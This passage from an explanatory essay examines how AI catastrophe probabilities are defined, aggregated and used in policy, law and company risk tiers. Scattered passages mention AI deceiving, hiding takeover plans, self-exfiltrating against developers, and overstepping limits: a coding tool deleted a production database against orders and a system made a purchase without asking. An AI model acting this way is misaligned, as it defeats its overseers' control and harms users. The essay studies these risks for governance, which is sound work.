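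The rule's effectiveness may be harder to agree on than the risk. If the $80 billion rule removes only 0.1% of the risk, its threshold rises from 1% to 10%, and if it removes 10%, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Two officials who agree on p(doom) could disagree about the rule because one thinks companies will evade it. Valuing lives is no easier, and deciding how to count disempowerment is harder still, so the approach moves some of the difficulty from forecasting to ethics.

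Thresholds also depend on the alternatives. A commenter under the post about Yudkowsky tells ordinary people that their p(doom) is above 1%, and adds that a passenger plane with a 1% chance of crashing would not take off. That is true, partly because the passengers can wait for another plane. People fleeing a bombarded city might board it without hesitation. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases sees more to lose by waiting, and so may accept a risk that someone with lower hopes would refuse.

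For some decisions, even large differences between outcomes don't matter much. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that, on typical worldviews, your actions probably shouldn't change much if you expect a takeover by misaligned AIs to kill 90% of people rather than 25%, or if you think it is 90% likely to cause extinction rather than 10%. This seems right for someone working to prevent takeovers. If they counted only deaths, moving from 25% to 90% would make prevention 3.6 times as valuable, but their uncertainty about whether a particular project will prevent anything is probably larger than that. The number of deaths matters even less if they also care about humanity's long-run future. The probability of AI takeover is therefore close to all this group needs to know about outcomes, though they would still need to know what their own work would change.

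The commenter who wanted the probability of a bad outcome to depend on the facts about misalignment and on the mitigation strategy says they constantly have to choose between working on futures where people follow one safety plan and futures where people follow another. The commenter says this choice obviously requires estimates of how much the work would change the risk in each. An overall probability of takeover doesn't provide those estimates, because it averages across all the futures. For the same reason, the commenter thinks forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive bear more directly on decisions than the probability of takeover does. Yet the commenter also considers "What's your P(AI takeover)" a perfectly reasonable question, and thinks it would be crazy to discuss takeover risk without ever giving an overall estimate.

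### Asking for a policy instead

Yudkowsky also wants probabilities that depend on what people do, but he objects that people with the same p(doom) may have "wildly different models", as Gina and Hugo do. He thinks most people lack the training to give a meaningful number, and that its real social role is that of a "weird astrological sign". He therefore proposes asking people for the minimum policy that is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

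One commenter who answered this question thinks that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence and that nobody can align superintelligence reliably. If AGI requires models several orders of magnitude larger than the leading ones, the commenter's minimum policy is a permanent worldwide halt, which China and the United States would enforce through a joint military treaty. If somebody could turn an existing model into AGI for less than $50 million, the commenter thinks there may be no policy that works. A government can learn from this answer what the commenter wants it to do and how that depends on the cost of building AGI, which it could not learn from a p(doom) of 90%.

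The question drew a lot of criticism, partly for its logic. If either of two treaties would prevent extinction, neither is necessary, so there may be no policy that is both necessary and sufficient. One commenter suggested asking for "a minimal sufficient policy" instead. Another, 1a3orn, asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant and why there should be only one, since several measures might be enough together even if none is enough alone. 1a3orn thought that asking for a single policy draws attention to dramatic actions. Someone replied that a combination of policies is also a policy, which seems to answer the logical objection but not the concern about attention.

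1a3orn's other criticism is that people derive their preferred policy from their picture of how AI will develop, just as they derive their p(doom). Asking for the policy might therefore help to build a coalition, in 1a3orn's view, but it wouldn't help people understand why they disagree. This is a fair complaint if the aim is to compare pictures of the future, but a minister choosing between policies would learn more from an answer about policies than from a probability. People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Another commenter recalled an argument about the value of free speech that went nowhere until the two people discussed specific rules for social media, on which they quickly agreed.

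Other replies addressed the objection that no policy brings the risk to zero. One defender of the question compared it to asking how to fix a door, where a sensible person says "replace the hinge" without giving a probability that the new hinge will work. A critic answered that fixing doors is vastly easier than predicting the future. The critic imagined asking someone in 1920 for the minimum necessary and sufficient policy to stop Germany from invading France within 50 years, and preferred to ask which policies best support peace between the two countries, and how.

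The critic is right that the acceptable level of risk must be stated. One reader suggested that "prevent" should mean a risk no higher than about the background risk of nuclear war. Someone else doubted that Yudkowsky meant this and remembered him saying that he would take any solution with a 50% chance of doom or less, but couldn't find the source. The first reader agreed that this was a reason to be dissatisfied with the guess. A policy that reduces the risk to 50% might be far milder than one that reduces it to 1%, so two people who agree about every fact could name very different policies. P(doom) has a similar problem because it leaves the event unstated.

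Policies are also harder to combine than probabilities, because researchers can take the median of a hundred probabilities but not of a treaty and a licensing law. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* concedes that his question is noticeably harder to answer than p(doom) and imposes more of an opinion about how to think. A more useful version for a decision-maker would name a few specific policies and ask for the probability of extinction under each. The answers could be used directly in the expected-value formula, and researchers could take a median for each policy.

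### What the forecasts are for

Some people give probabilities for reasons other than helping with a decision. Harford says people also make predictions to make small talk, get attention and build a reputation, among other reasons. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy. The ideas didn't work especially well, but Babson heavily advertised the forecasts that came true.

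A standard would be useful against this kind of forecasting, even if it helped nobody choose a policy. A forecaster who is free to pick a new event and deadline each time can always find something to advertise. If Babson had been required to answer the same questions as his rivals every year, his readers could have compared all of his answers with theirs.

Worrying about AI may also lead people to forget about nuclear war or pandemics. Harford reports that the AI models in the AIRO project estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050, and from AI at less than 5%. By these estimates, other dangers make up a large part of the total. The two figures together would be more useful than the AI figure alone to a foundation choosing which causes to fund, though it would still need to know how much its money could reduce each danger.

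Harford's most serious doubt is whether even an accurate forecast would help. His example, from Kees van der Heijden's book *Scenarios*, is about the planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power in the 1980s and 1990s, in millions of instructions per second, but hadn't thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't have shown whether customers would want the company's mainframes, or laptops and game consoles. Harford thinks the planners should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

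The planners' mistake was to treat high demand as a single event when the right response depended on what customers wanted. Building more mainframes is a good response if they want mainframes, but a disastrous one if they want laptops. Gina and Hugo's 10% has the same problem. This is a reason to describe several futures before choosing what to forecast, but a weaker reason to stop forecasting. A science-fiction writer could have warned the company about laptops, but the company would still have needed some idea of how likely they were before closing a factory. Harford accepts that forecasts can support good decisions where data is plentiful, as with traffic and the weather. He asks whether the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin serious conversations about regulating AI and preventing its harms.

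### How much of a standard survives

The objection succeeds against a standard that permits only one definition. If forecasters could publish only the probability that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the company, the insurer and the foundation would each lose information that could change their decisions, and no other single event would give all three the information they need.

This objection is much weaker against a common core of shared questions. If a survey includes one shared question and twenty of its own, decision-makers can ignore the shared answer and lose nothing. The shared question does take up respondents' time. If it takes three minutes of an hour-long survey, the researchers have a twentieth less time for other questions, but they can compare their panel's answers with those of other panels that were asked the same question.

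A common number also has uses that don't require a forecast for each action. The post about Yudkowsky argues that people who won't study the arguments themselves can reasonably defer to a rough consensus among people they trust, and that tracking mainstream experts' beliefs helps predict how society would respond to an intervention. A rough number also distinguishes someone who puts the probability at 0.1% from someone who puts it at 50%, and these two people will probably want different policies whatever exact event they have in mind.

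A common core would do harm if the shared number drew attention away from the others. Blackwell's argument applies only to detail that people read. If the foundation's staff saw the 10% in a headline and did not read the table below it, they would fund the control program whichever forecaster they were reading, and lose the same 0.04 points as if nobody had collected the detail.

Prominent numbers seem to have this effect. One commenter under the post avoids putting any number in a LessWrong article because about half of the discussion will then be about the number instead of the argument. Another has seen people give a p(doom) of 45% when they put extinction at 20% and takeover at 50%, and points out that a casual observer might mistake the 45% for the chance of extinction. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer his p(doom). He said he wasn't particularly confident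 in his answer, and that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the guesses seem more important than they are.

These are anecdotes about p(doom) as people use it now, without a definition. They support the worry that a single number attracts too much attention, but they don't show that defining the number would attract more. People who run surveys can also reduce the danger by never publishing the shared result alone.

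In the example of Gina and Hugo, adding two more shared questions would solve most of the problem. A probability for the end of 2031 would give the life insurer what it needs, and a probability of disempowerment without mass deaths would give the foundation most of what it needs. The company would still have to commission its own forecast, because few other people need to know what would happen if it delayed one model by a year.

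## What agreed wording cannot repair: weak evidence behind a probability

Even if everyone forecast the same event, the forecasts could still be what Hinton called wild guesses. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets aside the question of how much destruction counts as a catastrophe. He argues that vague definitions matter less than "the deeper problem" of asking for a probability at all when experts mostly lack the knowledge to give one.

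### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides. One has a star on it and two are blank. He gives three reasonable answers to the question of whether the next roll will show a star:

- 1/6 is how confident you can be that it will, since you know of only one side with a star.
- 1/3 is the probability you might estimate from the three sides you have seen.
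- 4/6 is how plausible a star is, since you can rule out only the two blank sides.

He calls the first number Belief and the last Plausibility. Belief in an outcome is the strength of the evidence for it, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them, 3/6 here, is ignorance. If you could see all six sides, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be the same number. The two terms come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics that Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book.

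The die combines randomness with ignorance, and Lohn thinks ignorance dominates with AI. He cites evidence that AI models keep up a deception 85% of the time once they have started, but experts still don't know when a model would start or how society would respond.

### Two ways to reach 25%

Lohn turns an expert's view into three numbers that add up to one, [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N the certainty that there won't be, and I the expert's ignorance. Belief in a catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. His formula for the probability leaves ignorance out:

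p = C / (C + N)

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] and the formula gives 1/3. Two very different experts can both arrive at 25%:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The expert in the top row claims to know everything relevant and thinks the rest is chance, like the roll of a four-sided die with one fatal side. A policymaker who trusts this expert can start weighing the cost of precautions, because more research would reveal nothing. The expert in the bottom row has almost no evidence either way, and is telling the policymaker that a catastrophe is entirely possible, that there is hardly any reason to expect one, and that research could move the estimate almost anywhere.

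People with very different probabilities could also agree about the evidence for a catastrophe. Lohn's example is the two groups in FRI's adversarial collaboration, whose estimates he gives as 25% and 0.1%. The triplets [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] produce those probabilities with the same Belief, 0.05%. In that case the groups would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the participants for triplets. Lohn infers from their arguments that their Beliefs probably differed.

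He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is. These questions are easy to ask, and the answers would distinguish the two experts in the table.

The formula is less convincing because, when ignorance is high, tiny changes in the evidence cause large changes in the probability. If the expert in the bottom row moved one thousandth from N to C, the probability would jump from 25% to 50%. An expert with slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, [0.001, 0, 0.999], would get a probability of 100%, though nobody with so little evidence would claim to be certain.

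The extra questions need a defined event as much as a probability does, because evidence that AI could kill a million people isn't evidence that it could kill everyone. Lohn says in one place that the adversarial collaboration's question was about existential catastrophe and in another that it was about extinction, though FRI's definition also covered a permanent collapse.

### Combining experts

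Suppose expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain, and neither admits to any ignorance. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Lohn combines them as follows:

1. The experts agree on a catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
2. They contradict each other with a weight of 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.
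3. Yager's rule treats the contradiction as ignorance. The result is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.
4. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and divides the other weights by 0.71 so that they add up to one. The result is [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%.

The combined Belief is lower than either expert's because each expert's estimate counts as separate evidence against a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represented ignorance instead, both rules would give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%.

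If ten experts each assign 15% to a catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives a Belief in catastrophe of about 3 in 100 million. If the 85% represents ignorance instead, the rule gives 80%. Neither number is a sensible summary of ten AI researchers' views, because both calculations treat each expert's estimate as independent evidence, and AI researchers have read many of the same papers. For experts who interpret shared evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works like an average. It gives about 17% for A and B in the case without ignorance.

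Lohn admits that no rule is right in every case and that some produce paradoxes, which he calls "an important shortcoming". He also accepts that his triplets, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". They might be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice in estimating, or more accurate if judging an expert's reliability is easier than judging whether the expert is right. He says his main aim is to communicate risk better. The two questions would probably do that, but the combination rules might not, since few readers would understand how combining 15% and 20% can give 4%.

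### Acting on a wide gap

A government deciding whether to impose a safety rule needs to know what the rule is worth. To calculate an expected value, it needs one number for each outcome, and that number will function as a probability whatever the government calls it. People who work with Belief and Plausibility have long accepted this. The usual solution, which Philippe Smets proposed in 1990, is the pignistic probability, from the Latin word for a wager. As *The Generalized Pignistic Transformation* explains, it divides ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. If the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is:

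P = C + I/2

Under the new formula, the first expert's triplet of [0.25, 0.75, 0] still gives a p(doom) of 25%, but the second expert's triplet of [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives 49.9% instead of 25%. The two experts no longer agree, although neither has changed their triplet.

When evidence is this weak, the answer can also depend almost entirely on how the outcomes are divided. Denœux's *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) points out that dividing them more finely changes the pignistic probability. Suppose a survey replaces "catastrophe" with extinction, disempowerment and mass death, and leaves "no catastrophe" as a single item. Three-quarters of the ignorance then goes to the catastrophes, and the second expert's total rises to 74.8%. If the survey instead divides "no catastrophe" into three kinds of good future, the probability of catastrophe falls to 25%.

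People who argue about AI face the same difficulty without using triplets. According to *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, anyone who is reasonably uncertain should allow at least a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years. A commenter, also reasoning from a lack of evidence, replied that people might develop it in any of a great many decades, so each decade should get far less than 1%.

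A decision-maker could also consider both ends of the gap. The $80 billion safety rule in the previous section was worth its cost if the probability that AI kills a tenth of humanity was above 1%. At the second expert's Belief of 0.1%, the rule loses $72 billion, and at the expert's Plausibility of 99.7%, it gains about $7.9 trillion. A government that judges each action by the worst case the evidence allows would adopt the rule, and one that judges each action by the best case would not.

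*Application of belief functions to medical image segmentation* (2022), a review of methods for analyzing medical scans, makes this choice depend on the task and the decision-maker's attitude. Another option is to take a weighted average of the two ends, an approach that *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) attributes to Jaffray. Here, a 1% weight on the pessimistic end is enough to justify the rule. That weight reflects how cautious the government is, and evidence about AI cannot determine what it should be.

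Comparing actions by their worst cases doesn't help if a rule might itself cause a catastrophe, for example by driving AI development to a less careful country. Adopting the rule and rejecting it then both have a terrible worst case, so comparing them gives no reason to choose either. Taken literally, the same method would also justify spending heavily to prevent any disaster that nobody has evidence against.

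The gap is more useful for deciding whether to learn more before acting. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues for spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, because the average of the two doesn't help people design a strategy. Someone who trusts the second expert would gain a lot from this research, while someone who trusts the first would gain nothing. But researchers could find out how much the research would help without using Belief and Plausibility, by asking forecasters for an ordinary probability and how far they expect it to move after two more years of research.

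### Are the probabilities fit for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more radical objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that no current estimate of existential risk from AI can provide one. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, or to companies using them.

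An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk with records of similar drivers. No records exist of anything similar to extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution about whether people could control a superintelligence. A good theory can make up for missing records. For example, scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency declines with size. Forecasters have no comparable model of technological progress and governance, so they rely on personal judgment.

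Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who predict different sets of events. The first always gives the true probability, and the second does the same except when it is below 1%, in which case they say 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

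That number is so large partly because the two predict different events. If they predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Roughly 1,000 would be enough if every event also had a probability below 1%. Exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than the thought experiment suggests. But nobody has 1,000 resolved forecasts of events that resemble extinction by AI, and skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over.

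Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. They say there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but don't discuss them because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions.

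The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused Kapoor of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". For Bayesians, a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, and it doesn't require records of similar events. As Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains, Bayesianism requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another. This is a good defense of having a p(doom), but it gives a government no reason to rely on any particular person's, since someone at 0.01% and someone at 90% can both be consistent.

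A better reply is that governments can't avoid estimating the risk somehow. Karger told 80,000 Hours that decision-makers already rely on implicit forecasts, and that policy debates assume the risks are large enough to matter without stating a starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to rely on an implicit forecast too. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if it is high.

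*AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, partly answers this. It repeats that the probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations" and recommends that policymakers prefer measures that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protections would help whether the risk is 0.01% or 50%.

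Other measures help or do harm depending on how AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting competition and open AI models, which anyone can download, though they concede that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Their recommendation depends on a probability they don't give, because it makes sense only if such an AI is unlikely enough for the benefits to outweigh the danger.

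In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan shift much of the argument from the size of the risk to a comparison of how well different policies would work, which may be easier to study. They accept that misuse of AI is a real risk and that restricting access might help for a short time. But they want stronger justification for restrictions imposed before any demonstrated harm, especially where society could protect itself in other ways, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

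### What better definitions could reduce

The AI experts in FRI's 2022 tournament disagreed widely even though they all answered the same question. A quarter of them put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less, a 48-fold difference. Changing the event from extinction to the death of a tenth of humanity raised the experts' median only fourfold. Their disagreement remained after months in which participants tried to persuade one another, so a clearer definition of extinction would hardly have brought them closer.

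Survey designers can reduce the confusion Lohn describes by stating whether respondents should estimate a likelihood or rate the strength of the evidence. Better definitions would also improve forecasts of AI progress. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They would rather see forecasts of AI's effects on the labor market or on military spending, though they admit these are harder to define.

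Agreed definitions have less effect on how people react to a number. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. If Khan had named the event, readers would have known what the 15% referred to but would still have disagreed about whether it was a small risk.

Choosing smaller events, as AIRO does, can give forecasters more evidence. To extrapolate from those events to extinction, researchers would need something like the relationship between the size and frequency of asteroid impacts, and nobody has found one for AI. An AI system planning a takeover might avoid causing smaller disasters first, so years without them would be only weak evidence of safety.

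Precise wording can even make weak evidence harder to notice, because a guess looks more like a measurement when it answers a carefully drafted question. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want forecasters to publish their evidence and methods with their numbers. Hubinger's ">10%" would have looked more authoritative as an answer to a question with a causal test and three judges, but he would have had no more evidence for it.

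## Definitions that trigger legal duties and company safeguards

Legislators and companies usually know what a definition of AI catastrophe is for before they write it, whereas forecasters rarely know who will use their numbers. If a risk or an event meets the definition, someone has to act, for example by reporting it to the government or keeping a model off the market. Knowing what the definition will trigger makes it easier to choose a threshold, but it doesn't improve the evidence.

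### Risk tiers

A risk tier is a category of danger with safeguards attached. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, call for a "gold standard" of such tiers for advanced AI. Their memo came out of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, held with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. Where numbers are available, the process would work roughly like this:

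1. The developer works out how a system could cause harm, including who might misuse it and how capable those people are, and estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm.
2. The two estimates together place the system in a tier, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" or "unacceptable".
3. The developer applies safeguards suited to that tier and estimates the risk again.
4. If no safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level, the developer doesn't release the system.

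Developers would repeat this from before training until after release. A system could move to a higher tier even if nobody altered it, for example if someone found a new way around its safeguards.

In the memo's example, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% might both be unacceptable. If the limit depends only on expected harm (probability times severity), these figures imply that the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. Caputo and colleagues meant the numbers only as an illustration, but anyone who sets real tiers has to judge how bad different harms are relative to each other, as the designers of the MIT severity scale did when they put deaths and lost democracy on the same level.

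The memo describes two ways to choose safeguards. Under a risk budget, a company can use any combination that brings the risk below the limit, so it can compare a technique that costs $500,000 with a cheaper one. Alternatively, a regulator can require particular safeguards, such as protection against theft of the model, whatever they cost.

Caputo and colleagues want a common standard partly because companies now manage risk in different and sometimes incompatible ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists frameworks from five American developers, each with its own name and version history. Researchers tend to examine these frameworks one at a time, although society bears the combined risk from all the developers.

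Suppose five companies each accept a 1% chance per year that their models will cause a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is 4.9% a year. A government can calculate this only if all five companies estimate the same event over the same period. If one company reports a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths, another reports a "moderate" biological risk, and a third reports that its model failed most of a test of laboratory skills, the government cannot combine these reports into one probability.

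The memo accepts that numbers won't work for every risk. Cybersecurity is among the best candidates, because people have managed it for decades, organizations already report attacks, and minor harms from AI will probably appear before major ones. Loss of control is much harder to quantify, because the possible outcomes vary widely in severity. Damage to fundamental rights or to the information people rely on may not be measurable at all.

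For risks like these, developers would write a set of representative scenarios. A scenario that came fully true would mark the top tier, and partial versions would mark lower ones. For loss of control, the top tier might be a system that copies itself to outside servers and keeps running against its developer's wishes, and a lower tier might be one that manages some of those steps in a test. If developers couldn't write even scenarios, they would base the tiers on what the model can do. With either method, a developer would know when to act, but neither produces numbers that a government could add up across companies, so the proposed standard would give a total only for risks that people can already quantify.

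Weak evidence is less of a problem for tiers than for a published probability, because the developer only needs to know which side of a limit a system is on. Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, so that a system just below a limit still gets the stricter treatment. The buffer would be wider where measurements are less reliable and where the potential harm is greater. Companies mostly set the limits at present, but the memo argues that the public and governments should set them instead.

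### Catastrophe in American and European law

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

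- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York had passed a different law, the RAISE Act, whose original version required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The governor reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's. The eventual compromise replaced much of the text but kept several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education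 (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. So does the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The governor of Illinois signed that act on 6 July 2026.

The EU AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale to the products and services that use the models. The market effect can come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can meet their duties under the act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The table compares these definitions with LEAP's question about the death of a tenth of humanity.

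| | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and code | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | No number | More than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million |
| Money | Or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | No number | Doesn't count |
| Causation | The model "materially contributes" in one of three ways | The risk is specific to the most advanced models | AI causes the deaths |
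| Single incident | Required | Not required, but the harm must be able to spread at scale | Not required, but the deaths must fall within five years |
| Time horizon | None | None | 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| Probability | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer decides what is acceptable | The forecaster's answer |

If an AI system commits 1,000 frauds of $2 million each, the losses total $2 billion, but a court applying the single-incident rule might count 1,000 incidents. An earlier draft of SB 53 also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That wording would have made this case much clearer. The draft also required more than 100 casualties, so the legislature broadened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold and narrowed it by dropping the "course of conduct" wording.

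The three state laws also exclude falls in share prices. A cyberattack that did $400 million of damage to property and reduced a company's market value by $50 billion would not meet the money threshold. Harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere doesn't count, and neither does harm from lawful activity by the federal government.

Two summaries of SB 53 change its definition, much as news reports changed Hubinger's deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the casualty threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four separate ways to qualify. On that reading, a model that briefly evaded its developer's control and hurt nobody would qualify. Brookings mentions "more than fifty deaths" but omits serious injuries, though a chemical attack that badly injured 60 people and killed none would meet the legal threshold.

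### Why the legal thresholds are so low

LEAP's death threshold is about 16 million times the one in the state laws. One reason is that officials need to be able to apply the laws. They can count the victims of an incident, but they could hardly check a company's claim that its model adds only 0.01% to the risk of extinction. A duty to report incidents would also be useless if it began only after a tenth of humanity had died.

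The duties are also fairly light. The state laws mainly require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments and report serious incidents. They don't ban models that pose a catastrophic risk. The less a measure costs, the smaller the disaster that can justify it. By the formula in the section on decisions, a reporting system that costs $1 million and removes 5% of the risk of a $1 billion incident is worth having if the incident is more than 2% likely. A ban that cost $1 billion and removed the whole risk of that incident would break even only if the incident were certain. If the same ban prevented a disaster that would kill a tenth of humanity, valued at $800 trillion as before, it would be worthwhile at any probability of that disaster above about one in 800,000.

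A low threshold, such as more than 50 deaths, also covers extinction, but it doesn't separate larger disasters from smaller ones. SB 53 allows several tiers of thresholds but doesn't require them, so a developer could comply while treating a risk of 51 deaths and a risk of eight billion in the same way.

Some duties begin at even lower levels of harm. In all three states, a developer must report a loss of control that injures one person. California allows 15 days for most reports, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In the EU, developers that follow the code must report a death within 10 days if their model led to it, even indirectly. The code allows only two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

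SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" in two ways. The main definition covers only frontier models, which take more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. The definition in its whistleblower protections also covers a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models. A single definition would have served one purpose badly, because an employee who sees danger in a smaller model needs the same protection, while the legislature may not want to require a full safety framework for every model.

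Fixed numbers can also go out of date in law. From 2027, a California department must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers it covers, but it does not have to review the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The people who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules for such models, but in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

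### Agreeing on the harm but not on the risk

None of these definitions specifies how likely a catastrophe must be before a company has to hold back a model. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use, but lets them choose those thresholds. The EU code goes further, because developers that follow it may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, include at least one tier the model hasn't reached, and add a safety margin. But CSET points out that developers still decide how much risk is acceptable. It sees an advantage in making them decide beforehand, since they can't quietly become more tolerant when a release is near.

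The code also lets developers choose how to express their estimates. One company can describe a risk as "moderate", while another can give ranges for its probability and for the damage in euros. Both would comply, but no one could combine their answers, so the problem that Caputo and colleagues describe remains even for companies that follow the same code.

The code requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may draw on surveys and forecasts that they produce with other companies. A company can use the estimate to judge how long it has to prepare the next set of safeguards, but estimates from different companies would be hard to compare unless their tiers matched.

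### Two definitions of loss of control

Two of the most widely negotiated definitions of loss of control differ. The EU code defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, defines it as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

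*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compares the code's and the report's definitions of loss of control. The code's wording doesn't require the loss to be permanent or even serious, so it could cover anything from a brief failure to a disaster. The report's wording requires that people can't easily regain control, but it doesn't specify whether a loss counts if recovery is possible but very costly.

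The definitions also differ on when loss of control first occurs. Read literally, the code's definition already applies to some events. One AI coding tool deleted a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. An OpenAI system that was supposed to find a user the cheapest option bought the product without asking. Both cases fit this reading of the code's definition because the user could not reliably direct the system, but neither fits the report's definition because the user could easily stop it. Forecasters asked when loss of control will first happen could therefore answer that it already has under the code's definition, or that it may never happen under the report's.

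To find out what researchers usually mean by the term, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and filtered them in three steps.

1. They looked for scenarios that gave either a detailed story or a detailed argument about how AI could cause some outcome.
2. They kept a scenario if it fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including the code's and the report's. This left 40.
3. They kept those with enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage, which left 12.

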